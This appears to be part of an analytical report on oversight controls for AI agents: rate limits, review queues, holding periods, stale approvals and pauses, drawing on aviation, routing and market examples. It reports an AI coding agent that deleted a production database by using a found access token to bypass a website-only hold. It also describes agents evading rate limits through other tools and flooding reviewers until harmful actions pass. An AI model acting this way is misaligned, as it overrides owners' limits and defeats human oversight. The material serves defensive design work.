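Some people may want human review to stay slow. Under blocking review, a slow reviewer limits how much agents can do, which also limits the effects of faults that nobody anticipated. More evidence can also arrive during the wait, such as a customer's complaint or the result of another check. A reviewer who spends longer on each case may notice more.

These benefits depend on whether the time is spent reviewing or waiting. A request that waits two hours for a six-minute review gets no more thought than one that waits two minutes. Longer reviews may improve judgement, but they also reduce capacity. If each review takes twelve minutes instead of six, the reviewer can handle only five an hour, and the company must cut requests from nine an hour to four to keep the average delay at one hour. Alternatively, it could add a second reviewer. Two reviewers who share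 one queue and each take twelve minutes per case could handle nine requests an hour with an average delay of 63 minutes.

A queue is also a poor way to slow agents down or gather evidence, because the delay grows with the amount of work waiting, regardless of how long a particular case needs. A holding period sets the wait directly. If review happens after the agents act, the queue doesn't slow them down at all, and a longer queue gives their mistakes more time to do harm.

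If review is slow, a company may also use it less. In He and colleagues' study, careful human review stayed slow, and the company sent a smaller share of its code through it. A company that wants to keep careful review therefore has to control how many requests reach it. It can decide in advance which actions need a person's judgement, and keep enough reviewers for the busiest periods.

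## Rate limits and minimum intervals between actions

A company can also limit how many actions an agent takes before anyone can respond. The simplest way is a minimum interval, which makes the agent wait a fixed time after each action. Many online services use a more flexible rule, the token bucket.

### The token bucket

An imaginary bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r new ones a minute until it is full. Each action uses up one token, and an agent that finds the bucket empty has to wait. At the start of any period of length L, the bucket holds at most b tokens, and at most rL more arrive before the period ends. The agent can therefore take no more than

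b + rL

actions in that time. If b is 20, r is 2 a minute and the monitoring latency L is 15 minutes, the most it can take is 50. If somebody then needs another ten minutes to stop the agent, L is 25 minutes and the maximum is 70.

An agent that tries to take ten actions a minute empties a full 20-token bucket in two and a half minutes, then slows to the refill rate of two a minute. Over 15 minutes it takes 50 actions instead of 150. A minimum interval of 30 seconds gives the same long-run rate but allows only 31 actions in that time, because it works like a bucket that holds one token. The larger bucket lets the agent catch up quickly after being idle.

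Some services instead count actions over fixed periods and reset the count at the end of each one, which lets an agent briefly exceed the intended rate. Under a cap of 50 actions per 15 minutes, an agent can take 100 actions within a minute or two by taking 50 just before the reset and 50 just after.

A company can also start from the number of actions it is willing to risk, N, and work out the refill rate:

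r = (N − b) ÷ L.

If N is 50 and b is 20, a five-minute delay allows six actions a minute, a 15-minute delay allows two, and a one-hour delay allows one every two minutes. Faster monitoring therefore lets the agents do more work at the same risk.

The limit helps less when the monitor gets its evidence from the actions themselves. In the earlier detection example, a monitor that gets 0.1 nats from each action needs about 92 actions to detect a fault, however fast they come. Suppose stopping the agents takes another 15 minutes after the alarm. At ten actions a minute, the fleet takes 92 actions before the alarm and 150 after it. At a steady two a minute, it takes 30 after the alarm but still 92 before it, spread over 46 minutes.

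The bucket also counts every action equally, so fifty refunds of $10 use as many tokens as fifty of $10,000. The company could instead require one token for each dollar refunded. A bucket that holds $1,000 and refills at $100 a minute allows at most $2,500 in refunds in 15 minutes. This works only for harm that the company can put a dollar value on in advance, and an agent that publishes the customer database does all its damage in one action. An agent might also write a script that makes a thousand payments, so the company should count payments where the payment system carries them out, not where the agent requests them.

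If each of 50 agents has its own token bucket, the fleet can take 2,500 actions in the 15 minutes. A shared bucket keeps the total at 50, but one faulty agent can use up the tokens that all the others need.

### Slowing the agents or slowing the correction

A rate limit on the agents slows the process that the overseer is trying to correct. If a fault doubles every two hours, no proportional correction works once the overseer's delay reaches 2.9 hours. If a minimum interval between actions halves the speed at which agents spread the fault, the fault doubles every four hours and that threshold rises to 5.8 hours.

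A token bucket has no effect on such a fault until the agents run short of tokens. After that, it limits the rate of wrong actions. Suppose a fault starts at one wrong action an hour and doubles every two hours, and a shared bucket caps the fleet at ten such actions an hour. Ignoring any saved tokens, the fault causes about 80 wrong actions in 12 hours instead of 182, and about 200 in 24 hours instead of 11,800.

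A limit on the correction can have the opposite effect. Suppose the refund reviewer has up-to-date figures and each evening orders a change worth half the excess. The permission system can move the error rate by only 5 per 1,000 a day, and it queues the rest of each order. An excess of 10 causes no trouble, because she orders a change of 5 and the system makes it at once. The table shows what happens if the rate jumps from 50 to 90.

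| Day | Error rate if unfinished changes stay in the queue | Error rate if the system drops them each evening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 50 | 53 |
| 13 | 25 | 50 |
| 18 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |

By day 8 the excess is gone, but the queue still holds ten days of tightening. The reviewer starts ordering looser permissions on day 9, but these orders first have to cancel out the queue, so the permissions keep tightening until the evening of day 12. The limit has added several days of delay to a loop that had none, but only because the fault was large. A company that tested its loop only on small faults would not find the problem.

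Dropping the unfinished part of each order removes the overshoot and adds almost no time. The cap suggested earlier for an AI agent that manages a review queue should work this way too. An emergency shutdown should be exempt from the cap.

### Control surfaces at full speed

Aircraft engineers have studied this problem for decades. In most fast aircraft, powered actuators move the surfaces on the wings and tail that the pilot uses to steer, and each actuator has a maximum speed. In an example from Klyde and Mitchell's *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, an actuator normally follows its commands 0.05 seconds late, but the lag grows to 0.15 seconds when the commands swing too far and too fast for it to keep up.

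If the commands swing by A degrees either side of the centre at angular frequency ω, and the surface can move at most V degrees a second, the limit adds a lag of about

arccos(πV ÷ (2Aω)).

The formula applies when the surface is moving at full speed almost all the time, and under it larger corrections arrive later. The X-15 rocket plane began to oscillate at 3.3 radians a second as it landed from its first flight in 1959. Its tail surfaces could move at up to 15 degrees a second, and at that frequency commands of 3 degrees stay within that limit. By the formula, commands of 9 degrees come out 0.20 seconds late and commands of 15 degrees 0.33 seconds late. Standard tests that ignored the limit rated the X-15 as not prone to oscillation.

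*Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) gives 45 degrees as the typical phase margin of an unstable fighter's flight control system. The formula gives a lag of 45 degrees when the commands call for about 2.2 times the maximum speed, so a pilot who moves the stick hard enough can use up the whole margin.

This happened to a Swedish JAS 39 Gripen during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official accident report, describes how the pilot rolled further than he intended as he came out of a slow turn. When he corrected, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft's responses increasingly lagged behind the stick. The Gripen is unstable by design, so a computer was moving the same surfaces to keep it steady. Because of the delays, the pilot and the computer at one point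 both raised the nose together. The aircraft was out of control about 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people reported injuries, mostly fairly minor.

The Gripen had a warning light for control surfaces that kept moving at their maximum rate. Its designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms from some sensors, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. This light came on after the pilot had lost control. In tests that spring, pilots had found it distracting, and the evaluation recommended changing its threshold or removing it.

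The effect of a speed limit can depend on whether an aircraft is stable by itself. Klyde and Mitchell describe a 1997 project in which three US Air Force test pilots flew an aircraft that could imitate others, with seven different limits on the speed of its elevator, the surface that raises and lowers the nose. When it imitated a stable aircraft, no pilot reported an oscillation, even at the lowest limit of 10 degrees a second. A limit of 30 degrees a second slightly improved the pilots' ratings because it softened an abrupt response. When the aircraft imitated an unstable one that depended on constant computer corrections, every reduction in the limit led to at least one growing oscillation. In a later simulator study of the unstable version, six of seven pilots lost control. The seventh, who corrected the least aggressively, flew it twice without difficulty.

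Saab fixed the Gripen in a way similar to dropping the reviewer's queue. Flight International reported that new software limited the effect of stick movements when the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, and removed the lag when the pilot quickly reversed the stick. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson found that their method of compensating for the lag greatly improved stability margins.

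Permission systems are much slower than control surfaces and have no hydraulics, so the figures don't apply to them, but the arrangement might. If a human overseer and an automatic controller both change permissions through a rate-limited system, a large human correction can use up the capacity the automatic controller needs. The company could reserve part of the capacity for the automatic controller.

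### Routers that have to wait

Measurements of the Internet provide evidence about independent machines that have to wait between actions. The Internet consists of many separately run networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to send neighbouring routers messages about which destinations they can reach and by what path. No central controller checks the result. Routers follow fixed rules and can't plan or learn, so they resemble AI agents only in that each acts on the others' messages.

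When a destination goes offline, a router that loses its direct path switches to one through a neighbour. That neighbour may have lost its own path too but not yet announced it, so routers can try one dead path after another. In *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence*, Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues (2001) measured this on the Internet and found that routers could take tens of minutes to settle on consistent routes after a fault.

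BGP sets a minimum interval, 30 seconds by default, between a router's successive announcements about the same destination to the same neighbour. During the wait, the router can receive several updates and then announce only its latest choice of path. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) describes a case with five connected routers in which one router changes its preferred path twice during a single wait, so its neighbours never have to react to the first change.

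The wait also slows the routers' response when a destination becomes unreachable. In a simple model of n fully connected routers, they need at least n − 1 rounds of announcements to establish that the destination has gone, and each round lasts one interval. Ten routers therefore need at least four and a half minutes at the default setting. With a five-second interval they could finish in 45 seconds, if that is long enough for each round's messages to arrive. Otherwise, the routers act on incomplete information and send more messages, which take time to process.

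An intermediate interval should therefore work best, unlike the earlier cases in which a moderate delay was worst. Timothy Griffin and Brian Premore found such an optimum in simulations in 2001. *The optical rate-limiting timer of BGP for routing convergence* reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model and tests it in simulations and on PlanetLab, an international research network. It estimates that the best interval for the Internet may be three to six seconds, a tenth to a fifth of the default.

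Some networks can skip the minimum interval between route updates. *BGP convergence in an MRAI-free Internet* simulated all the networks that made up the Internet and removed the interval from more and more of them. Routers agreed on routes sooner as more networks dropped the interval, until only about 10% still used it. Below 10%, the number of messages after a lost route rose sharply, and routers could take longer to agree if they processed messages slowly.

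The right setting also depends on the equipment. In *A survey on BGP MRAI timer values in practice*, Heitz (2021), an engineer at the router maker Cisco, explains that the interval reduces duplicate messages in networks with many alternative connections, but can slow some routers when they resend their whole table of routes. He suggests timing a full resend with no interval, then setting the interval to about half that time and measuring again. A company could use the same kind of trial to tune the wait between messages in a group of AI agents.

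### Penalties that mistake a search for misbehaviour

BGP also has a stricter limit, called route flap damping, for routes that keep appearing and disappearing. A router keeps a penalty score for each route it hears about from each neighbour. With Cisco's default settings in 2002, a withdrawal added 1,000 points and a change of path added 500. The score halved every 15 minutes. If the score passed 2,000, the router stopped using the route until the score fell to 750, or for an hour at most. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) lists the aims as reducing the load on routers and preventing sustained oscillations, without slowing down routes that are generally well behaved.

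Mao and colleagues showed that route flap damping, which makes routers temporarily ignore routes that change too often, could greatly delay recovery from a single fault. When a route disappears once, routers search for alternatives and announce a series of further changes. In the five-router case, a router outside the group receives three changes of path and then a withdrawal, which together add almost 2,500 points to the route's penalty score. The router then ignores the route for about 26 minutes, even if the fault lasted only a few.

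They then simulated groups of different sizes, with 50 runs for each. One router withdrew a route and announced it again 500 seconds later, and they measured how long outside routers attached to the group took to get a working route back. This took less than 30 seconds without damping. With damping, at least one outside router suppressed the route in every run with a group of five, and the wait reached an hour in large groups.

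Unexpectedly, only outages of intermediate length led to the extra wait. If the route came back within the 30-second interval, the two changes merged into one and caused no suppression. In the group of five, an outage of more than about 1,600 seconds also caused no suppression, because the penalty had decayed by the time the route returned.

The two limits also affected each other. When Mao and colleagues cut the minimum interval from 30 seconds to 5, the routers sent more announcements and collected more penalty points, so the route took longer to come back. Halving the penalty for a change of path shortened the wait, and suppression then started only in larger groups.

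Pei, Massey and Zhang later found in simulations that damping works as intended only when a route keeps going up and down. When a route changes only a few times, damping makes routers take longer to agree. Mao and colleagues proposed that damping ignore the steady series of path changes typical of a search after a failure, which removed the problem in every network layout they tested.

A company that suspends agents after a certain number of errors could make the same mistake. Suppose a payment service breaks down and an agent tries four other ways to make the same refund. If each attempt counts as a separate error, the company may suspend a sound agent for the rest of the day because of one fault that someone has already fixed. The company could avoid this by counting service failures once per cause. But it would have to distinguish these failures from refusals of permission, because an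 agent that keeps trying to get around a refusal may be doing something dangerous. Each of those attempts could count as a separate error.

### Retry surges

When an agent reaches a rate limit, it usually tries again later. If many agents reach the limit together and wait the same amount of time, they also retry together. Suppose 50 agents simultaneously contact a payment service that accepts ten requests a minute and tells the rest to try again in one minute. The service receives 50 requests, then 40, then 30 and so on, for a total of 150 requests to make 50 payments. With 500 agents, the total would be 12,750.

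Rejecting requests also takes work, and this can turn a short failure into a permanent one. Suppose that a rejection takes a fifth as much work as a payment, that six new requests arrive each minute, and that every rejected agent tries again a minute later. If N requests arrive in a minute, and N is more than ten, the service can complete

(10 − 0.2N) ÷ 0.8

of them.

| Requests in a minute | Payments completed |
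|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 7.5 |
| 26 | 6 |
| 30 | 5 |
| 50 | 0 |

At 26 requests a minute, the service completes payments exactly as fast as new ones arrive. The backlog clears if requests stay below that rate but grows if they exceed it, even though the service could easily handle six requests a minute in normal conditions. A five-minute breakdown leaves 30 agents waiting, so the service never recovers unless some of them stop trying.

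The usual remedy combines exponential backoff with random timing. An agent doubles its wait after each failure, so it retries less often the longer a problem lasts. Doubling alone doesn't separate agents that failed at the same moment, because they all double the same wait, so each agent also picks a random time within its waiting period. If 50 agents each pick a random moment in the next five minutes, any given minute has about a 42% chance of receiving more than ten requests. If the waiting period is ten minutes, the chance falls to about 1%. The agents don't need to know how many others are waiting, since each failure makes them spread out further.

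Random delays can also cause problems. Mao and colleagues' simulation randomly varied the minimum interval, as the BGP specification suggests, and the time routers took to process each message. This sometimes made messages arrive out of order, which changed the penalties that routers accumulated. Varying delays could trigger suppression in a group of only three routers, where the simple model predicts none. An AI agent that must cancel an order before refunding it should therefore retry the two steps in sequence after a single random wait.

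A program should choose the random wait, not the language model. Copies of the same model with the same instructions may pick similar numbers, which would bring the surge back. The agent should also check the case again before it retries, because a refund that was correct at 9 a.m. may be wrong by noon if a colleague has already paid it.

The experiments with language-model agents described so far delayed the agents' messages or, in the beer game, capped the size of their orders. None varied how often an agent could act, so the results from aircraft and routers apply to AI agents only by analogy. The bound of b + rL holds for anything that has to use a token for each action, including an AI agent.

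Language-model agents could also respond to a limit in ways that a router can't, such as by switching to a tool with no limit or combining several actions into one. A company could test for this by giving agents the same tasks under several limits. It should count retries, actions that agents take through other tools, and wrong actions that they complete before somebody stops them.

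## Holding actions and pausing systems

A rate limit does little to contain an action that causes all its damage at once. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

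Railway, the company that hosted the database, already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent its command to Railway's programming interface, which carried out deletions at once. Railway recovered the data and added the 48-hour wait to that interface too.

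Such a wait is a holding period, a deliberate gap between the decision to act and the act, during which somebody can cancel it. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Somebody can still cancel the action.
2. Somebody examines it in time and can tell whether it is wrong.
3. Waiting costs less than the errors it prevents.
4. The facts behind the decision don't change during the wait.

Each of them can fail.

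### Cancelling and examining

Nobody could cancel the PocketOS deletion because the hold applied only to deletions made through the website, and the agent used another route. A hold therefore belongs in the system that carries out the action, where every request has to pass through it.

The owner also has to know that a deletion is pending. If a service hides the data at once and erases it 48 hours later, the resulting outage alerts the owner. If it leaves the data in use until the deadline, the owner may notice nothing until the data is gone. The start time matters too, since a 48-hour hold that begins at 6 p.m. on Friday ends before anyone is back at work on Monday.

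People asked to approve an agent's actions often approve ones they shouldn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

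Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the prompt matters. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that were apparent only from the agent's earlier steps. For example, an agent might build a file from data the user wanted kept private, then ask to send it to an approved auditor.

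| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, so the clearer finding is that reviewers need to see the instructions and the history. The volunteers were also unpaid and saw far more unsafe requests than a real reviewer would, which may have made them more alert.

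The results still suggest that a company should put its effort into better descriptions rather than longer holds. Suppose a six-hour hold gives the reviewer time to reach 95% of requests, and the rest go ahead unreviewed. With the short description, she would stop about 43% of unsafe actions. Doubling the hold would raise that to 45%. Keeping the hold at six hours and stating the combined effect in the description would raise it to 72%.

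### Choosing the length

The figure of 95% comes from the review queue described earlier, in which delays follow an exponential distribution. If the average delay is *m* hours, the share of reviews that finish within a hold of *h* hours is

1 − e^(−h/m).

With an average of two hours, a six-hour hold covers 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, of reviews. A hold of about three times the average always covers 95% of reviews, and one of 4.6 times the average covers 99%. But the average rises steeply as the reviewer nears full capacity, so a fixed hold then covers a smaller share of reviews.

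| Requests per hour, for a reviewer who can handle ten | Average delay | Share reviewed within six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 99.8% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 95% |
| 9.8 | 5 hours | 70% |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 45% |

If requests rise by 4%, from 9.5 an hour to 9.9, and stay there, a hold that covered nearly every review will cover fewer than half. A company that sets the hold's length in a quiet month will find it too short when errors surge.

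More coverage isn't always worth the wait. Suppose the hold always runs its full length unless somebody cancels, as Railway's does. Let *c* be the cost of an hour's wait, *q* the chance that an action is wrong and *H* the harm if it is. If the reviewer catches every wrong action she reaches in time, the average cost per action is

c × h + q × H × e^(−h/m),

which is lowest when

h = m × ln(qH ÷ (cm)).

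With a two-hour average delay and 7% of actions wrong, a six-hour hold is best if an error does as much harm as about 570 hours of waiting. If errors are ten times as harmful, the best hold is only 4.6 hours longer. If an error does less harm than about 29 hours of waiting, it is best not to hold actions.

The answer changes if the company releases each action as soon as the reviewer approves it. The average cost then becomes

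c × m × (1 − e^(−h/m)) + q × H × e^(−h/m),

which is a weighted average of *cm*, the cost of waiting for every review, and *qH*, the cost of reviewing nothing. One of those extremes is always at least as cheap as any hold in between. This follows from the exponential distribution, under which a request that has already waited six hours still has two more to go on average. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it still is. In practice, an unusually long silence may mean that the reviewer has gone home, and the company should send the request to somebody else.

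### When the time runs out

A company also has to decide what happens if a hold expires before anyone has reviewed the action. Suppose it holds 1,000 refunds for six hours, and 70 of them are wrong.

| | Average delay of 2 hours | Average delay of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds not reviewed in time | 50 | 549 |
| Wrong refunds paid if expiry permits them | 3 or 4 | 38 |
| Correct refunds refused if expiry forbids them | 46 | 510 |

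If *V* is the value of a correct action, permitting an action is better than holding it when *q* × *H* is less than (1 − *q*) × *V*. At an error rate of 7%, a wrong action must do less than about 13 times as much harm as a correct one does good for permitting to be better. The calculation should use the error rate among unreviewed actions, which may be higher than 7% if the reviewer leaves hard cases until last.

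An agent or an attacker can exploit either rule for what happens when a hold expires without review. If the action goes ahead, they can flood the reviewer with requests and wait for a harmful one to go through. If the action is blocked, the same flood stops legitimate work.

Hossain and colleagues tested a related rule in software. Their automatic gate blocked an action if it broke the user's policy or if there was too little evidence to tell. For one agent, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell slightly. The test didn't involve a time limit, but it shows that a system can forbid actions by default without blocking much legitimate work when a program can decide most cases.

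### When waiting costs more than the error

Forbidding an action isn't safe if the action is a repair. Compound, a blockchain lending service, required every software change to go through public review, a vote and a waiting period. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the process was meant to stop anyone from quickly forcing through malicious code. In 2021, an upgrade approved this way turned out to have a bug that paid users too much. The fix had to go through the same process, which took at least seven days.

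Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had the controls to stop the payments in the meantime, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Morris (2021), in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*, put the mistaken payments at more than $90 million. The waiting period hadn't helped anyone find the bug, and it then delayed the fix.

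A company can avoid this by letting actions that only stop something skip the delay. Compound could have let a small group suspend payments immediately while keeping the seven-day process for restarting or changing them. But this group could then suspend payments for bad reasons, and Compound had adopted its process partly to take such decisions away from the company that built it.

### Approvals that go stale

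A correct approval can become wrong while the action waits. If the facts behind a refund change at random about once a week, 3.5% of approvals will be out of date after six hours and 25% after 48. So although a longer hold catches more errors, it also creates some.

Some approvals go stale much faster than others. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examined five simulated systems that adjust their own settings, and compared the verdict on each proposed change with the verdict on the same change eight time steps later. 5.3% of verdicts had changed in one system and 48.4% in another. A single expiry time for every kind of approval would be too long for some and needlessly short for others.

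Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had a large outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 because a program relied on an out-of-date check. The outage involved no AI agent and no planned hold. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program, the Planner, that regularly wrote new plans for which network addresses should serve customers of a database called DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

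That night, one Enactor passed its check and then got stuck retrying updates. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. As the second Enactor began deleting old plans, the delayed Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one without checking again. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which was now in force, and with it every address for the database in that region. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Customers had trouble connecting to the database for almost three hours, and problems in services that relied on it lasted until the next afternoon.

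The Enactor had checked the right thing, but too early. A holding period creates the same kind of gap between checking and acting by design, so an approval made at the start of a six-hour hold needs another check at the end.

### Checking again at the moment of action

The usual remedy for outdated approvals is to record the facts behind each approval and compare them with the current facts just before acting. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), somebody approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. The change cancels the approval, so the payment can't go out. Each approval also works only once, which stops a retry from paying the invoice twice.

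*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports that a system that checked only whether somebody had withdrawn the approval passed every cancellation test but failed every test in which the underlying version had changed. Saving the exact request doesn't solve this problem either. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes storing a snapshot of the request so that the agent carries out what the reviewer approved. That prevents the request from changing, but the world can still change around it, as it did with the delayed Enactor, which applied exactly the plan it had checked.

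AI agents create gaps between checking and acting even without a hold, because they take time to think. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office and banking tasks and judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between one step and the next. Combining the check and the action into a single tool shrank the gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten web-browsing agents on pages that changed while the agent was planning. For example, a ticket's price might rise from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy it for at most $600. All ten agents failed on at least some kinds of change. The researchers then modified one agent to check for changes just before each action and stop if it found any. That agent had failed all 14 test cases before the modification and failed none afterwards, even with ten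 attempts at each. Just warning the agent in its instructions that pages might change made no measurable difference.

The check took less than 0.05 seconds, but a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between it and the action. Databases close this gap by making the check part of the action, so a change goes through only if the record hasn't changed since the program read it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers offer agents something similar. Their check also blocks actions after harmless changes to the page, such as a new advertisement, and sending every such case back to a company's reviewers would lengthen the review queue.

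*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) ties approvals to particular facts instead. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later became invalid. It stopped 14 of the actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The replay shows that the rules work as written, but not that a company would choose the right facts to record.

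Expiry can also cause problems. During the Amazon outage, a system that manages servers had to renew a time-limited lease on each one. Renewals took so long that they expired before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The system made no progress until engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the system. An approval queue could fail the same way if agents resubmit every expired request and the old copies stay in the queue.

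### Pausing a whole system

A company can also pause everything or only the corrections. During the Amazon outage, engineers paused only the corrections. Some new servers started work before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed them. The system kept removing servers and putting them back, which overloaded the health checks and delayed them further. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off the automatic removals, and the connection errors stopped. They switched the removals back on that afternoon, once the delayed settings had arrived.

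Financial markets provide more evidence about pausing the system itself. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Part of the fall came from stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off another sale.

*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes a five-second trading pause in the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The exchange's software paused trading after the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second. During the pause, traders could cancel or change orders and place most kinds of new ones, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

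The pause stopped the fast part of the system while leaving the slower part free to respond, just as a holding period stops an agent but not its reviewer. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew after the pause. But the pause may not have caused all of this change. Duffy ran the company that owned the exchange, and his own account mentions renewed buying at the lowest price, apparently just before the pause.

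The pause also covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling for minutes. Duffy says that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in some of them, orders went to other venues with fewer buyers, which made the falls worse. Similarly, an AI agent that finds one tool paused may turn to another that is less protected.

China's experience was very different. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the country's main share index stopped all trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached the two limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for only about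 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January.

### Rushing to beat the pause

People who expect a pause may hurry to act before it. Suppose a trader could gain $1 by waiting for a calmer moment to sell, but would lose $10 if the market closed first. She should wait only if the chance of a closure is below about 9%. Every trader who sells early pushes the price closer to the limit that triggers a closure, which raises that chance for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect. A five-second pause gives her much less reason to hurry. If being locked out would cost her only ten cents, she should wait unless the chance of a pause is above about 91%.

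Jian and colleagues found partial support for the effect in China. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, but volatility otherwise stayed the same and the price was no more likely to fall at any given moment. They did not find this pattern in an earlier period when the index moved just as far without the rule. But the rule was in force for only four trading days, so other differences between the two periods could have affected the result.

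*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and three co-authors, combined a mathematical model with US E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. MIT Sloan reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared the level that triggers a halt, as the model predicted. Volatility tends to be high during large falls anyway, so this evidence is weaker without a comparison like the Chinese one. Even in the model, halts can leave investors better or worse off overall, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

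Evidence from the four US trading halts of March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the limit. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by a trade body for exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The effect may depend on the design, since a 7% fall halted US trading for only 15 minutes but closed the Chinese market for the day.

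Chen recommends setting the limit well outside a market's normal swings and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on price alone. None of these studies tested AI agents, but by analogy, if a fleet of refund agents has an error rate that normally moves between 40 and 60 per 1,000, a day-long freeze triggered at 65 would happen too often. If the agents or the staff who use them could see the rate climbing, they might rush to finish their work and make more errors. A short freeze that preserves unfinished work would give them less reason to rush.

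### Sorting actions by risk

Holding every action would make most agents useless, so current guidance sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they are to undo. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that an agent carry out low-risk, reversible actions on its own, notify a person while carrying out medium-risk actions, and wait for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. If no reviewer answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. The company has to decide which default is safe, and doing nothing may be unsafe, as Compound found.

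*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the same three tiers, with an example of each: reading a file, saving a draft email and taking an irreversible step. It also suggests the system could learn the tiers from its user, by no longer asking about actions the user always approves. This is risky for anything beyond routine actions, because a user who approves everything may have stopped reading the prompts.

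*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientists that sorts actions in a similar way. By default, its agents can read data and change files in the user's own project without asking. They must always ask before submitting a workflow, which is a set of computing jobs, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues, without offering a test, for letting reversible steps run freely and stopping only for the few that matter, because teams tend to bypass controls that slow everything down.

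A 48-hour undo like Railway's falls between notification and approval. The action goes ahead unless somebody objects, but it becomes permanent only later. This suits deletions, which rarely need to be final at once, and takes a reviewer's time only when something looks wrong.

Researchers have tested parts of this guidance. The experiments above support showing reviewers the history behind a request and checking again just before the action. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested when to ask for confirmation in an experiment with 48 people. Confirming an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end cut the time to finish a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. The reported results don't show whether people stopped more harmful actions.

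None of these studies compares three tiers with a single rule for all actions, compares different holding periods or expiry rules for AI agents, or measures how often people act on a notification before it is too late. Hossain and colleagues' auditor example shows that sorting by type of action can also miss violations, because sending a file to an approved recipient looks routine in any tier. Their monitor, which tracks where each file's contents came from, detected 89% of 120 violations, so a system that relied on it to choose the tier would still let about one in nine through.
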